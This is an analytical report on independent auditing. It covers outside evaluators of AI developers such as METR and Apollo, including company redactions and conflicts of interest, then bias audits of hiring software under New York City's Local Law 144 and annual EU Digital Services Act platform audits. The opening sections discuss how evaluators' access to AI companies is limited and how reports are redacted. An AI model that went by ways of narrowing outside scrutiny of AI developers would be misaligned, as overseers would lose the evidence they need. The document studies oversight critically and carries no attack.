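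Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) describes a discrepancy between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, which METR could see because it had read the private one. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An evaluator with only the public report could hardly have reached these conclusions with confidence.

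Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Amodei had promised not to redact a finding simply because it was unfavourable, but Chiodo thinks that a company that reserves any right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That seems too strong, because some of these details could help a competitor or a criminal. The weakness is that the audited company decides which details those are. A regulator or a second evaluator with the same access could review the redactions, much as the engineering colleges re-checked readings in Gujarat.

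Evaluators' financial ties to AI companies are a further difficulty. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic is working with Accenture, a consultancy whose business includes helping clients adopt AI. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, and acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. One of OpenAI's four assessors is Goodfire, which studies the internals of AI models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

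### Protection for auditors with bad news

An embedded evaluator's freedom to publish depends largely on its contract. Apollo has agreed to place six people at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

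These terms are better than none, and METR's redaction notice shows that such a right can be useful. But the company doesn't have to renew the contract. Mowshowitz also argues that OpenAI's arrangements fall short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged, a shortfall that an evaluator is in a poor position to contest.

Auditors who work without a company's permission have no contract to lose, but they may face legal action. Farley and Lansang quote one who called the law probably the "biggest barrier", because the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act could make it a crime to break a website's terms of service while collecting data. In 2020 a federal court declined to read the act that way for research, in a case brought by Sandvig, who had made a proposal for testing algorithms in 2014. Farley and Lansang note that auditors were still worried after such rulings.

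Assigning auditors to companies, instead of letting companies choose them, would protect auditors more directly than a promise about redaction. In Gujarat's new system, a plant that disliked its readings could not dismiss the auditor or withhold the fee.

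## Bias audits of hiring software in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to commission bias audits of their hiring software. It was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Employers choose and pay the auditors, who measure how often the software favours people of each sex and race. Employers must publish the figures, but may keep using the software whatever the figures are. When the requirement took effect, news outlets reported that companies would have to prove their software "isn't sexist or racist", but the law does not require this.

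### Which tools count

Suppose a retailer in Manhattan leases software that scores applicants for shop jobs from 0 to 100. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers tools that screen candidates for employment or employees for promotion, and leaves out ordinary software such as spreadsheets and junk email filters. The scorer therefore looks like a covered tool. But the law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces it, has defined those words narrowly. According to the law firm briefing DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool counts only if the employer does one of three things:

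- relies on the tool's output alone;
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
- uses the output to overrule human judgement or other factors that pointed the other way.

A retailer needs an audit if it rejects everyone whom its hiring software scores below 60, but not if it gives the score a weight of 30%, an interview 40% and a work sample 30%. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) calls the law's definition of the tools it covers "an awkward mix of technical features and organizational features". A job seeker could encounter the same product at two companies, only one of which has had it audited, because the companies describe their internal procedures differently.

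In some cases, even an employer acting in good faith may struggle to tell whether it needs an audit. In New York City's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools*, one commenter asked about a candidate score based 90% on panel interviews and 10% on a machine-learning tool. If the "output" is the combined score, an employer that ranks candidates by it relies on it alone and needs an audit. If the output is only the machine-learning part, it counts for far less than the interviews, and the employer needs no audit.

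Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, and the law gives nobody a formal way to challenge that decision. The Manhattan retailer can decide that its scorer is outside the law and never tell anyone, unlike a federal agency that exempts one of its own systems.

### The audit, the notice and the fine

If the retailer decides that the law does apply, it has to take these steps:

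1. Engage an independent auditor, who must have no financial stake in the company or the result.
2. Have the auditor calculate how applicants fare by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.
3. Post a summary of the results on the employment section of its website.
4. Tell candidates that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses.
5. Get a new audit every year for as long as it uses the tool.

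All of these duties fall on the employer, although it usually leases the software from a vendor. Wright and colleagues explain that the city can regulate employers within its borders but not developers based elsewhere. As a result, neither the employer nor its auditor typically has the training data or can examine how the software works.

DLA Piper describes a right to "opt out" by requesting another selection process, but according to Wright and colleagues, employers don't have to provide one unless another law requires it, for instance to accommodate a disability. An applicant who reads the notice and objects to the software may therefore have to either accept it or not apply.

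The penalty is $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts separately, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day for 365 days. The total could be higher, because Fisher Phillips counts three separate notice duties and finds no cap on the fines. The law doesn't specify whether violations are counted per system, per applicant or per job advertisement. Rejected applicants can't sue under the law, so in practice the fines depend on the city enforcing it.

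### The impact ratio

The main figure in every audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group with the highest rate. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The men's impact ratio is 1 and the women's is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

That figure matters in US employment law because of the four-fifths rule, under which federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The women in this example are exactly at this threshold, and if one fewer had advanced, their ratio would have been 0.78. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces many workplace civil rights laws, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb", and it isn't the legal test for discrimination.

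Local Law 144 doesn't adopt the four-fifths rule or any other pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply. Other discrimination laws still apply to that employer, but different bodies enforce them, and Local Law 144 doesn't require anyone to send them the audit results. Illinois, by contrast, has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026 (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

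A ratio of 0.8 from 200 applicants is also very uncertain. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two selection rates and *n*₁ and *n*₂ the numbers of applicants, an approximate 95% interval runs from the ratio divided by *k* to the ratio multiplied by *k*, where

*k* = exp(1.96 × √[(1 − *p*₁)/(*n*₁*p*₁) + (1 − *p*₂)/(*n*₂*p*₂)]).

In the example, the square root is √(0.6/40 + 0.5/50), or about 0.158, and the interval runs from 0.59 to 1.09. The results are therefore compatible both with software that advances women at little more than half the men's rate and with software that slightly favours women. With 10,000 people in each group and the same selection rates, the interval narrows to about 0.78 to 0.83. Chance alone would then be very unlikely to produce this gap, but the true ratio could still be above or below 0.8.

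Small samples can also make fair software look biased. If the software advances men and women at the same underlying rate of 45%, and 100 of each apply, there is roughly a 15% chance that one group's observed rate will be less than four-fifths of the other's. The law requires the rates and ratios but no margin of error, so readers have to calculate the margin from the applicant numbers, if the employer gives them.

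Many tools, like the retailer's, score people and leave the employer to choose the cut-off. Auditors of these tools calculate the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The audit would report that the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1. But if the retailer interviews only the top 200 applicants, and these are 140 men and 60 women, the ratio of their interview rates is 0.06/0.14, or 0.43. A woman deciding whether to apply could not learn this from the published ratio, even though it is correct.

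Another objection in the public comments was that the audit consists entirely of impact ratios and so treats any difference between groups as bias. This criticism is fair, because groups of applicants can differ in relevant experience, and an unbiased tool may then produce unequal rates. A tool that picked people at random would get excellent ratios in a large sample but give the employer no information about who could do the job. Still, a low ratio is a good reason to investigate, and the law's more serious weakness is probably that it doesn't require anyone to do so.

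The audits also cover only sex and race or ethnicity, leaving out age, disability and pregnancy, among other grounds on which employers have long discriminated. The EEOC's first settlement over algorithmic hiring bias, in 2023, concerned software that automatically rejected older applicants, a form of bias that a New York audit would not have tested for.

### Applicants of unknown sex or race

Many applicants don't state their sex or race, and the law lets auditors leave them out of the ratios as long as the audit gives their number. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, worked out how much these omissions could matter. If *s* of a group's *n* known applicants advanced, and *x* more applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate lies between

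*s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*).

The lower estimate of a group's selection rate assumes that all applicants whose group is unknown belonged to it and that the software rejected them. The upper estimate assumes that they all belonged to it and advanced. Dividing each estimate by the selection rate of the most selected group gives a range for the impact ratio.

Suppose that 50 more people applied to the retailer without stating their sex. The men's rate stays at 50% throughout this calculation.

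| Assumption about the 50 | Women's selection rate | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All women, none advanced | 40/150 = 27% | 0.53 |
| Half women, none of whom advanced | 40/125 = 32% | 0.64 |
| Left out, as the law allows | 40/100 = 40% | 0.80 |
| Half women, all of whom advanced | 65/125 = 52% | 1.04 |
| All women, all advanced | 90/150 = 60% | 1.20 |

The women's ratio could therefore be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. A figure above 1 means that women would have become the most selected group. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the extremes are unlikely, since people who skip a question about sex probably aren't all the same sex. But having more applicants wouldn't narrow the range if the same share of them skipped the question. With 10,000 known men, 10,000 known women and 5,000 applicants of unknown sex, the sampling error is tiny but the range is still 0.53 to 1.2.

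Gerchick and colleagues suggest that auditors also report how many of the unknown applicants advanced. Suppose 22 of the 50 did. If all 50 were women, the women's ratio would be a reassuring 0.83. But if the 22 who advanced were men and the other 28 were women, the ratio would again be 0.53. The extra figure makes some explanations less plausible, but the only real remedy is to get more applicants to answer the question.

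### Searching for the audits

Soon after the law took effect, Fleischer-Black searched for published audit results, using tips from lawyers and auditors, and found results from five companies (*NYC AI Audit Law*).

In a larger search, Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and look through the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). Surveys suggest that hiring software is widespread, so these numbers are surprisingly low.

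An employer with no audit report on its website hasn't necessarily broken the law. It may not use such a tool, or may use one that it has decided the law doesn't cover. It may have sent its notices by email or post. It may also have put the report where students couldn't find it, still be looking for an auditor, never have heard of the law, or have commissioned an audit and kept it private. The first few of these are lawful and the last few generally aren't, but researchers can't tell them apart from outside. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

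Employers have a financial reason to stay in that position. An audit that shows a low ratio could help a rejected applicant or a federal regulator bring a discrimination case, which can cost far more than the fines for having no audit. No federal body has promised to protect employers that publish bad results to comply with the city law. A cautious lawyer might well advise a client to give the software slightly less weight in hiring decisions and skip the audit.

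This also makes the published ratios hard to interpret. Gerchick and colleagues report that Wright's team collected 386 impact ratios from 13 unique reports, and that 96% of the ratios were above 0.8. This might mean that most hiring software treats groups fairly evenly, or equally that employers with poor results kept them private or decided that the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor.

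### What 116 audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over more than a year collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations, some of them vendors rather than employers. The reports contained 116 separate audits of particular tools and positions. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had an audit report. An industry report found that more than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants, though much of that software may not be covered by the law. The city has no central collection of audits, and some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the earlier results were lost unless somebody had saved a copy.

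In the main results, 53% of the audits had at least one group with an impact ratio below 0.8. This looks worse than the earlier 96%, but the two findings are compatible because the 53% is a share of audits and the 96% is a share of ratios. Wright's 13 reports held about 30 ratios each, so even if only 4% of ratios are low, that is about one per report on average. Some of the low ratios may be due to chance, because each audit compares many groups.

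All the low ratios appeared when auditors divided applicants by race, or by race and sex together, and none came from comparing men with women overall. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's. The rest showed no clear pattern.

Missing data was the most common problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and in several audits the people left out far outnumbered those included. Gerchick and colleagues applied their bounds to the audits that gave the number of missing applicants, and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed that the missing applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. Neither percentage estimates how many tools discriminate. The proportional assumption seems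 more realistic, although nobody knows whether people who withhold their race resemble those who state it. The 70% is also partly due to very small groups, such as Native Hawaiian applicants, where a few missing people can change the ratio drastically.

Auditors are supposed to use records of real applicants, and may use "test data" only if there aren't enough records for a statistically significant audit. About 75% of the reports used real records, 16% used test data, and the rest were unclear. In at least one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a standard random-number function. In another, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate. Random scores will show almost no difference between large groups whatever the real software does, so an audit that uses them doesn't test the software.

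Even an audit based on real records may include few or no applicants to the employer that posts it, because the law lets auditors pool records from several employers that use the same product. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on the interview software HireVue that seemed to share some of the same underlying results. Employers set different cut-offs and attract different applicants, so a pooled ratio of 0.9 could combine one employer's 1.0 with another's 0.7.

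Auditors also calculated the ratio in different ways. By the law's definition it can never be more than 1, yet 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above 1, generally because the auditor had left out some group when choosing the comparison group. Suppose 8 of 10 applicants from a very small group advance, along with half of the white applicants. The white applicants' ratio is 0.63 if the auditor compares them with the small group, and 1 if the auditor ignores that group. The rules let auditors omit the ratios of groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which keeps out some unreliable numbers but often leaves the smallest minorities with no result.

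Some companies nevertheless made sweeping claims about their results. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version didn't give the number of applicants in each group. Because the law set no pass mark, companies set their own. One auditor passed tools for which it lacked demographic data on most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

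There is little evidence on whether audits led employers to stop using their tools. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 audit reports from 2023. Some of the other employers may have dropped the software after seeing the results or to avoid the cost of another audit. They may also have changed how they used it so that the law no longer applied, or stopped publishing their audits. A missing report is weak evidence for any of these explanations.

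### The state's audit of the city

DiNapoli, the state comptroller, examined how the city enforced the hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. His auditors called the enforcement "ineffective". They interviewed city officials, read the department's files, tested its complaint system and repeated some of its checks.

The department relied mainly on complaints, so the auditors tested the process by calling 311, the city's helpline, to file some. DLA Piper reports that 75% of these test calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* describes one case in which the operator told the caller to complain to the employer they were calling about. The city received very few real complaints, and the department hadn't tried to find out why. Many applicants wouldn't know they had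 grounds to complain, because an employer that ignores the law doesn't send them a notice either.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how the companies had posted the results. The violations are only potential because the state's auditors don't decide whether a company has broken city law. Fewer than 17 companies may be involved. Even so, differences of judgement can't easily explain the gap between one and 17. The department didn't use its workbook for these reviews or consult the city's technology office, though it could have done both.

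The 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, so they were among the employers that had made the most visible effort to comply. The review couldn't detect an employer that used a covered tool and published nothing, which is the more serious breach.

Sources disagree about whether the department could have searched for such employers. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave it no power to investigate without a complaint. The Comptroller's auditors found that the law allows proactive enforcement but the department rarely attempted it. They suggested starting with companies named in federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints. The department's review of the 32 companies suggests that it could at least look at public documents without a complaint.

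The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. Its claim about non-compliance is weak, because it had hardly looked for evidence and most of the test complaints had been misdirected. Its point about resources is more persuasive, since a proper investigation has to establish how a company weighs a score against everything else it considers. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to fix the complaint system, monitor whether companies renew their audits each year, consult the technology office, and use interviews and software demonstrations in its investigations. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations the state's auditors had identified.

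### Employers, auditors and the city in 2026

Lawyers for employers took the state's audit as a warning. DLA Piper advised companies to list all their hiring software, examine how much weight they gave each tool's output, and not assume that a vendor's audit complied with the law. It also suggested having outside lawyers review existing audits under legal privilege, which generally lets a company keep the findings confidential. This is sensible advice for employers and may lead to better audits, but the public may never learn of any problems the review finds in the software.

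In interviews that Gerchick and colleagues cite, auditors said they had serious difficulty getting the data they needed, and worried that the law's vagueness would let bad actors pick favourable data. Timko and Schmidt, who work for the audit firm DCI Consulting Group, expect more structured enforcement if the city keeps its promises. Their firm would benefit from that enforcement, and it also produced all the reports in which Gerchick and colleagues noticed duplicated results.

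Gerchick and colleagues propose requiring employers to register an audit with the city before using a tool, keep old audits online, and explain who reviewed the results and what the company changed. A public register would make existing audits much easier to find. It would do less about employers that decide they don't need an audit, unless they also had to register that decision and their reasons.

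The city has since become tougher on companies in general. Sam Levine, a former consumer protection chief at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the department in 2026. He has more money and staff than his predecessor had, and a new research and analytics division. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, advises clients to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026), an article about Levine's plans for AI in the labour newspaper The Chief, emphasises the enforcement of existing laws.

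Levine's early priorities have included pricing and subscriptions as well as algorithmic decisions. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), which lists the rules it plans to write by June 2027, covers hidden fees, funeral prices and horse-drawn cabs but not hiring software. The department can enforce the current rules without writing new ones, but the narrow definition that lets employers decide they aren't covered will probably stay for now. In 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law. The Comptroller's auditors described such actions as rare, and the city does not seem to have announced a fine under the law in 2026.

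New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools and automated hiring tools affect employees. To learn more than earlier researchers did, its researchers will need information from employers that have never published an audit.

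## Annual audits of large online platforms in the European Union

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to commission an independent audit every year. The European Commission, the EU's executive, decides which services must comply, whereas New York's employers can quietly decide that their audit law doesn't apply to them. The Commission designates services that reach at least 45 million people a month in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The audits also cover far more than selection rates, since each platform has dozens of duties concerning illegal content, advertising, children and recommendations.

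### The yearly cycle

The first audits, published in late 2024, covered 19 services, including Facebook, TikTok, Amazon, Google Search and Wikipedia. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT as a search engine and Roblox and Reddit as platforms (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). These three have until the end of December to meet the extra duties, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*, so their first audits are still to come.

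Many of the duties concern two kinds of AI system. For recommender systems, which choose what each user sees next, the platform must explain the main parameters and offer at least one version that doesn't rely on a profile of the user. For moderation systems, which find posts that break the law or the platform's own rules, the platform must tell users why it removed something and let them complain. Articles 34 and 35 add a broader duty to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to children, elections or fundamental rights. The audit also covers any code of conduct that the platform has signed under the Act.

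The platform chooses and pays the auditor, within limits. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026), a study of the first round of audits, describes them. The auditor can't have sold the platform other services in the previous 12 months, can't take a fee that depends on the result, and can't serve the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The platform has to give the auditor access to its data, premises, staff and algorithmic systems.

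For each duty, the auditor reaches one of three conclusions. "Positive" means that the platform complies, "positive with comments" that it complies but could do better, and "negative" that it doesn't comply. An auditor who lacks the evidence to reach any of these must explain why, in what auditors call a disclaimer of opinion. The overall opinion is based on the conclusions for each duty, and a single negative one makes it negative.

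A platform that receives less than a positive opinion has a month to answer the auditor's recommendations in an audit implementation report. It may reject a recommendation, but it must justify doing so and propose another way to comply. For example, if an auditor told a video site to automate its slow replies to people who report illegal videos, the site could hire more staff instead, as long as it explained how this would fix the delays.

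### Nineteen negative opinions out of 23

In the second round, published in late 2025, 19 of 23 audits ended in a negative overall opinion, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). Two other platforms, Temu and XNXX, had not published their audits by December. KPMG audits platforms itself, including TikTok, Amazon and AliExpress in the first round, so it has an interest in how the system looks, but anyone can check its counts against the public reports.

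| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Audits counted | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 16 | 19 |
| Overall opinion positive, with or without comments | 1 | 2 |
| No overall opinion | 2 (probably) | 2 |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Most platforms could get a negative overall opinion when only 6% of the separate conclusions were negative, because one negative conclusion is enough. If each of 70 duties had an independent 6% chance of a negative conclusion, only about 1% of platforms would have none (0.94⁷⁰ ≈ 0.013). In practice failures cluster on some platforms, so a few more avoid a negative opinion. The overall opinion is therefore not much use to readers, since a platform that fails one reporting duty gets the same label as one that fails 17 duties.

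Published counts of negative results in the first round of audits seem to conflict. KPMG's percentages imply 16 negative overall opinions. *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, an article in KPMG's journal *Compact*, reports that every audit except Wikipedia's included negative conclusions, which would make 18 audits. Zornetta's table lists "not compliant" duties at only eight platforms.

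The first two counts agree if two platforms received negative conclusions on particular duties but no overall opinion, as Facebook and Instagram did a year later. The third differs because Zornetta's table has a "partly compliant" category that the law doesn't recognise. If duties in that category are counted as failures, 132 of the table's 1,195 conclusions (11%) are negative, and 18 platforms have at least one. Both results match the KPMG figures, so the auditors probably gave formal negative conclusions on most of the "partly compliant" duties.

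These percentages cover only the duties on which auditors reached a conclusion. Zornetta's table lists another 110 on which they reached none, 53 because the Commission was investigating and 57 for lack of evidence.

Platforms probably complied better in the second round, but part of the fall from 11% to 6% may have other causes. Four of the platforms were new, and X had changed to an auditor that issued no negative conclusions. Results could also change a lot from year to year under the same auditor. Wikipedia went from no negative conclusions to the highest share of any platform. KPMG's method exaggerates this change, because Wikipedia's auditor gave one opinion for each article of the law and KPMG counted that opinion once for every duty in the article.

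The trend also differed between duties. Negative conclusions on recommender systems fell from 13% to 25% of platforms in the first round to none in the second. But the share of platforms that failed to properly notify people of decisions about content they had reported rose from 15% to 43%.

### Checking records instead of algorithms

Auditors found errors in some companies' published figures. At the online retailer Zalando, they recalculated figures from internal data and got different numbers from those in the company's transparency report. Booking.com had published inaccurate totals of government orders about illegal products. LinkedIn had no documented inventory of the systems behind its figures, and its auditor could neither confirm nor reject the figures.

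Three accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the 19 first-round audits. They used methods that accounting firms know well, such as reading policies, interviewing staff, checking settings and comparing samples of records. Zornetta found limited evidence of independent testing beyond what the platforms supplied. Holznagel gives an example in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*. To check that Facebook confirms receipt when somebody reports a post, EY described inspecting "a submission". A system that often fails could still pass a check of one report. A tester could have estimated the failure rate by sending several hundred reports in different languages, from both the app and the website.

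The auditors were even more cautious about algorithms. In its audit of YouTube, EY gave no opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", and KPMG and Deloitte used similar wording for TikTok and LinkedIn. EY compared YouTube's code and model documentation with the public description of its recommender system. This helps establish whether the description is accurate, but not whether the recommendations are safe for a 14-year-old.

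Holznagel calls EY's statement a "white flag". The Commission's detailed rules partly excuse the auditors, because they require tests of algorithms only when an auditor has reasonable doubts about compliance. But as Holznagel points out, researchers, journalists and whistleblowers have given plenty of reasons for doubt.

Auditors treated systemic risks in much the same way. EY inspected the criteria and thresholds that YouTube used to score each risk, but gave no sign of having scored any risks itself. This was a procedure audit, although the duty being audited is meant to change how the service behaves.

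Platforms also supplied many of the definitions used in their audits. EY's agreement with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, did not allow EY to give opinions on legal interpretation. Facebook defined "timely" handling of a complaint as within 72 hours. It defined "frequently" posting illegal content as at least seven infringements in a year, and blocked users for 24 hours when they reached seven. An auditor could confirm that Facebook followed these definitions without asking whether they were strict enough. But outsiders learned of the definitions only because the audits were public, and can now object to them.

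### Three duties on four platforms

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared how auditors checked the same three duties on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first round of audits.

| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after a change of settings | Checked that the option existed and was easy to find | Could not get enough evidence that the options worked throughout the year |
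| Show no profile-based ads to users known to be minors | Reported validating the age categories, but gave no method or error rate | Accepted the user's stated age; Meta shows these users no ads at all | Left the platform's ability to determine age unexamined during a Commission investigation |
| Target no ads by sensitive data, such as health or religion | Checked that advertisers couldn't select such categories | Relied on a contract that made someone else responsible for the advertiser's data | Tested that the system blocked forbidden keywords |

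None of the methods for the third duty would detect an advertiser who reached people with an illness by targeting an innocent-looking interest they share. The methods for the first duty test different things, since a setting can be easy to find but have no effect. Two platforms that behave identically could therefore receive different audit conclusions, depending on the method used.

Solarova and colleagues also noticed that TikTok got negative conclusions where its auditor admitted that the evidence was incomplete, while YouTube got positive ones on claims without published statistics. If this is a general pattern, platforms fare worse when their auditors are open about gaps in the evidence. But four reports from one round are a small sample, and the researchers could read only the public versions. EY may have put its error rates in a confidential annex.

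The explanations that platforms generate for their own recommendations are a poor substitute for testing. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never left a comment. Such explanations are therefore weak evidence for an auditor checking whether TikTok describes its recommender system accurately.

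### Tests with simulated users

Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors also create accounts, have software operate them as a person might, and record what the platform shows them. So far, researchers have done most tests of this kind, along with some journalists and campaign groups. For advertising to minors, the proposed test would work like this:

1. Create two sets of accounts that differ only in age, one aged 14 to 17 and the other 18 to 25, with the same mix of interests, genders and countries.
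2. Give each account a history by searching for and watching videos on its assigned interest, such as gaming or fitness.
3. Run the accounts for up to an hour a day over 20 days.
4. Count the ads that match each account's interest, and compare the two sets.

If the minors don't see significantly fewer matching ads than the adults, Solarova and colleagues would conclude that the platform is profiling them.

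That rule could fail a platform that obeys the law, because in a small test even a large difference may not be statistically significant. It could also pass a platform that merely halved its profile-based ads to minors, although the law forbids them altogether. An ad for a game may also appear without any profiling, because the video beside it is about games. Comparing minors with one another might work better. If one group has watched gaming videos and another fitness videos, and both then watch the same cookery video, extra gaming ads for the first group would be good evidence that the platform had used their viewing history.

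Solarova and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Each platform needs its own software, simulated users behave less naturally than people, and other researchers have struggled to replicate such tests. The example uses accounts that give a young age, so it can't show what happens to a 13-year-old who claims to be 20. Simulated users also can't reveal whether a company trains its moderators properly, so the older kind of audit would still be necessary. But the test would measure what the platform does, and an auditor could repeat it every month.

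Simulated users are less suited to judging moderation. For that, *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) proposes that auditors sample content and have people assess its legality. The results depend heavily on whether they sample before or after moderation. Suppose users upload 1,000 posts, of which 50 are illegal, and moderators remove 40 of these along with 20 lawful posts by mistake. Someone who samples the remaining posts will find that about 1% are illegal, but will learn nothing about the 40 correct removals or the 20 wrong ones. Outside researchers usually see only the remaining posts, but an auditor with the access promised in Article 37 could also sample the uploads.

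### Silence during investigations

In the first round of audits, EY reached no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties because the Commission was investigating the platform's compliance with them. Those duties included handling reports about illegal content, protecting minors and assessing systemic risks. Auditors of Instagram, TikTok and AliExpress also reached no conclusion on duties that the Commission was investigating.

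They were following guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry body to which EY, Deloitte, KPMG and the accounting firm BDO belong. Albert explains in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that the group's concern is that the Commission may hold important evidence the auditor hasn't seen. Albert suspects another motive is to avoid the legal or professional trouble an auditor could face if its opinion later clashed with the Commission's findings.

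Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that allows auditors to skip a duty for this reason. EY wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully, so lack of access was not the obstacle. The possibility of unseen evidence limits what an auditor can conclude, but the auditor could still test the duty, report the results and mention the investigation as a caveat. Skipping these duties leaves the public with no independent opinion on the ones the regulator is most worried about. By December 2025, the Commission had not formally said whether it accepts the practice.

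### X changes its auditor

The Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, in December 2023, partly over systemic risks. X's first auditor, the consultancy FTI Consulting, still examined X's duties on systemic risks, contrary to the guidance. In its August 2024 report, FTI found X compliant with 72 duties and non-compliant with nine. X was the only platform in that round to get negative conclusions on systemic risks.

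FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, moderation, advertising and use of data affected those risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from data but failed to produce it. Under its policy of "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach", X leaves more borderline posts online but shows them to fewer people. FTI criticised X for counting this only as a way to reduce risk, and expected it to consider that leaving the posts up could also add to the risk.

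X responded in September in its *Audit Implementation Report* (2024). According to Albert, it refused to carry out the recommendations on systemic risk, arguing that the Commission was still investigating, the law was unclear and FTI's findings might conflict with the Commission's eventual decision. Albert calls this a weak excuse. Under the law, a platform may reject a recommendation but is expected to propose another way to comply.

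For the second round X hired BDO, which followed the industry guidance. BDO's *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) divides 75 requirements into three groups:

- 51 got a positive conclusion, with or without comments.
- 14 concerned situations that had not arisen during the year, so BDO checked only the design of X's procedures.
- 10 were under investigation, and BDO did not test them. They included the systemic risk duties that X had failed the year before.

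BDO's overall opinion was nevertheless negative. BDO explained that the opinion would have been "positive with comments" without the ten untested requirements. But under the rule BDO quotes, an opinion is negative if the auditor has found at least one failure, and BDO had found none. EY faced a similar gap at Facebook and Instagram and gave no overall opinion. A reader who compared only the overall opinions would think X had failed in both years for similar reasons.

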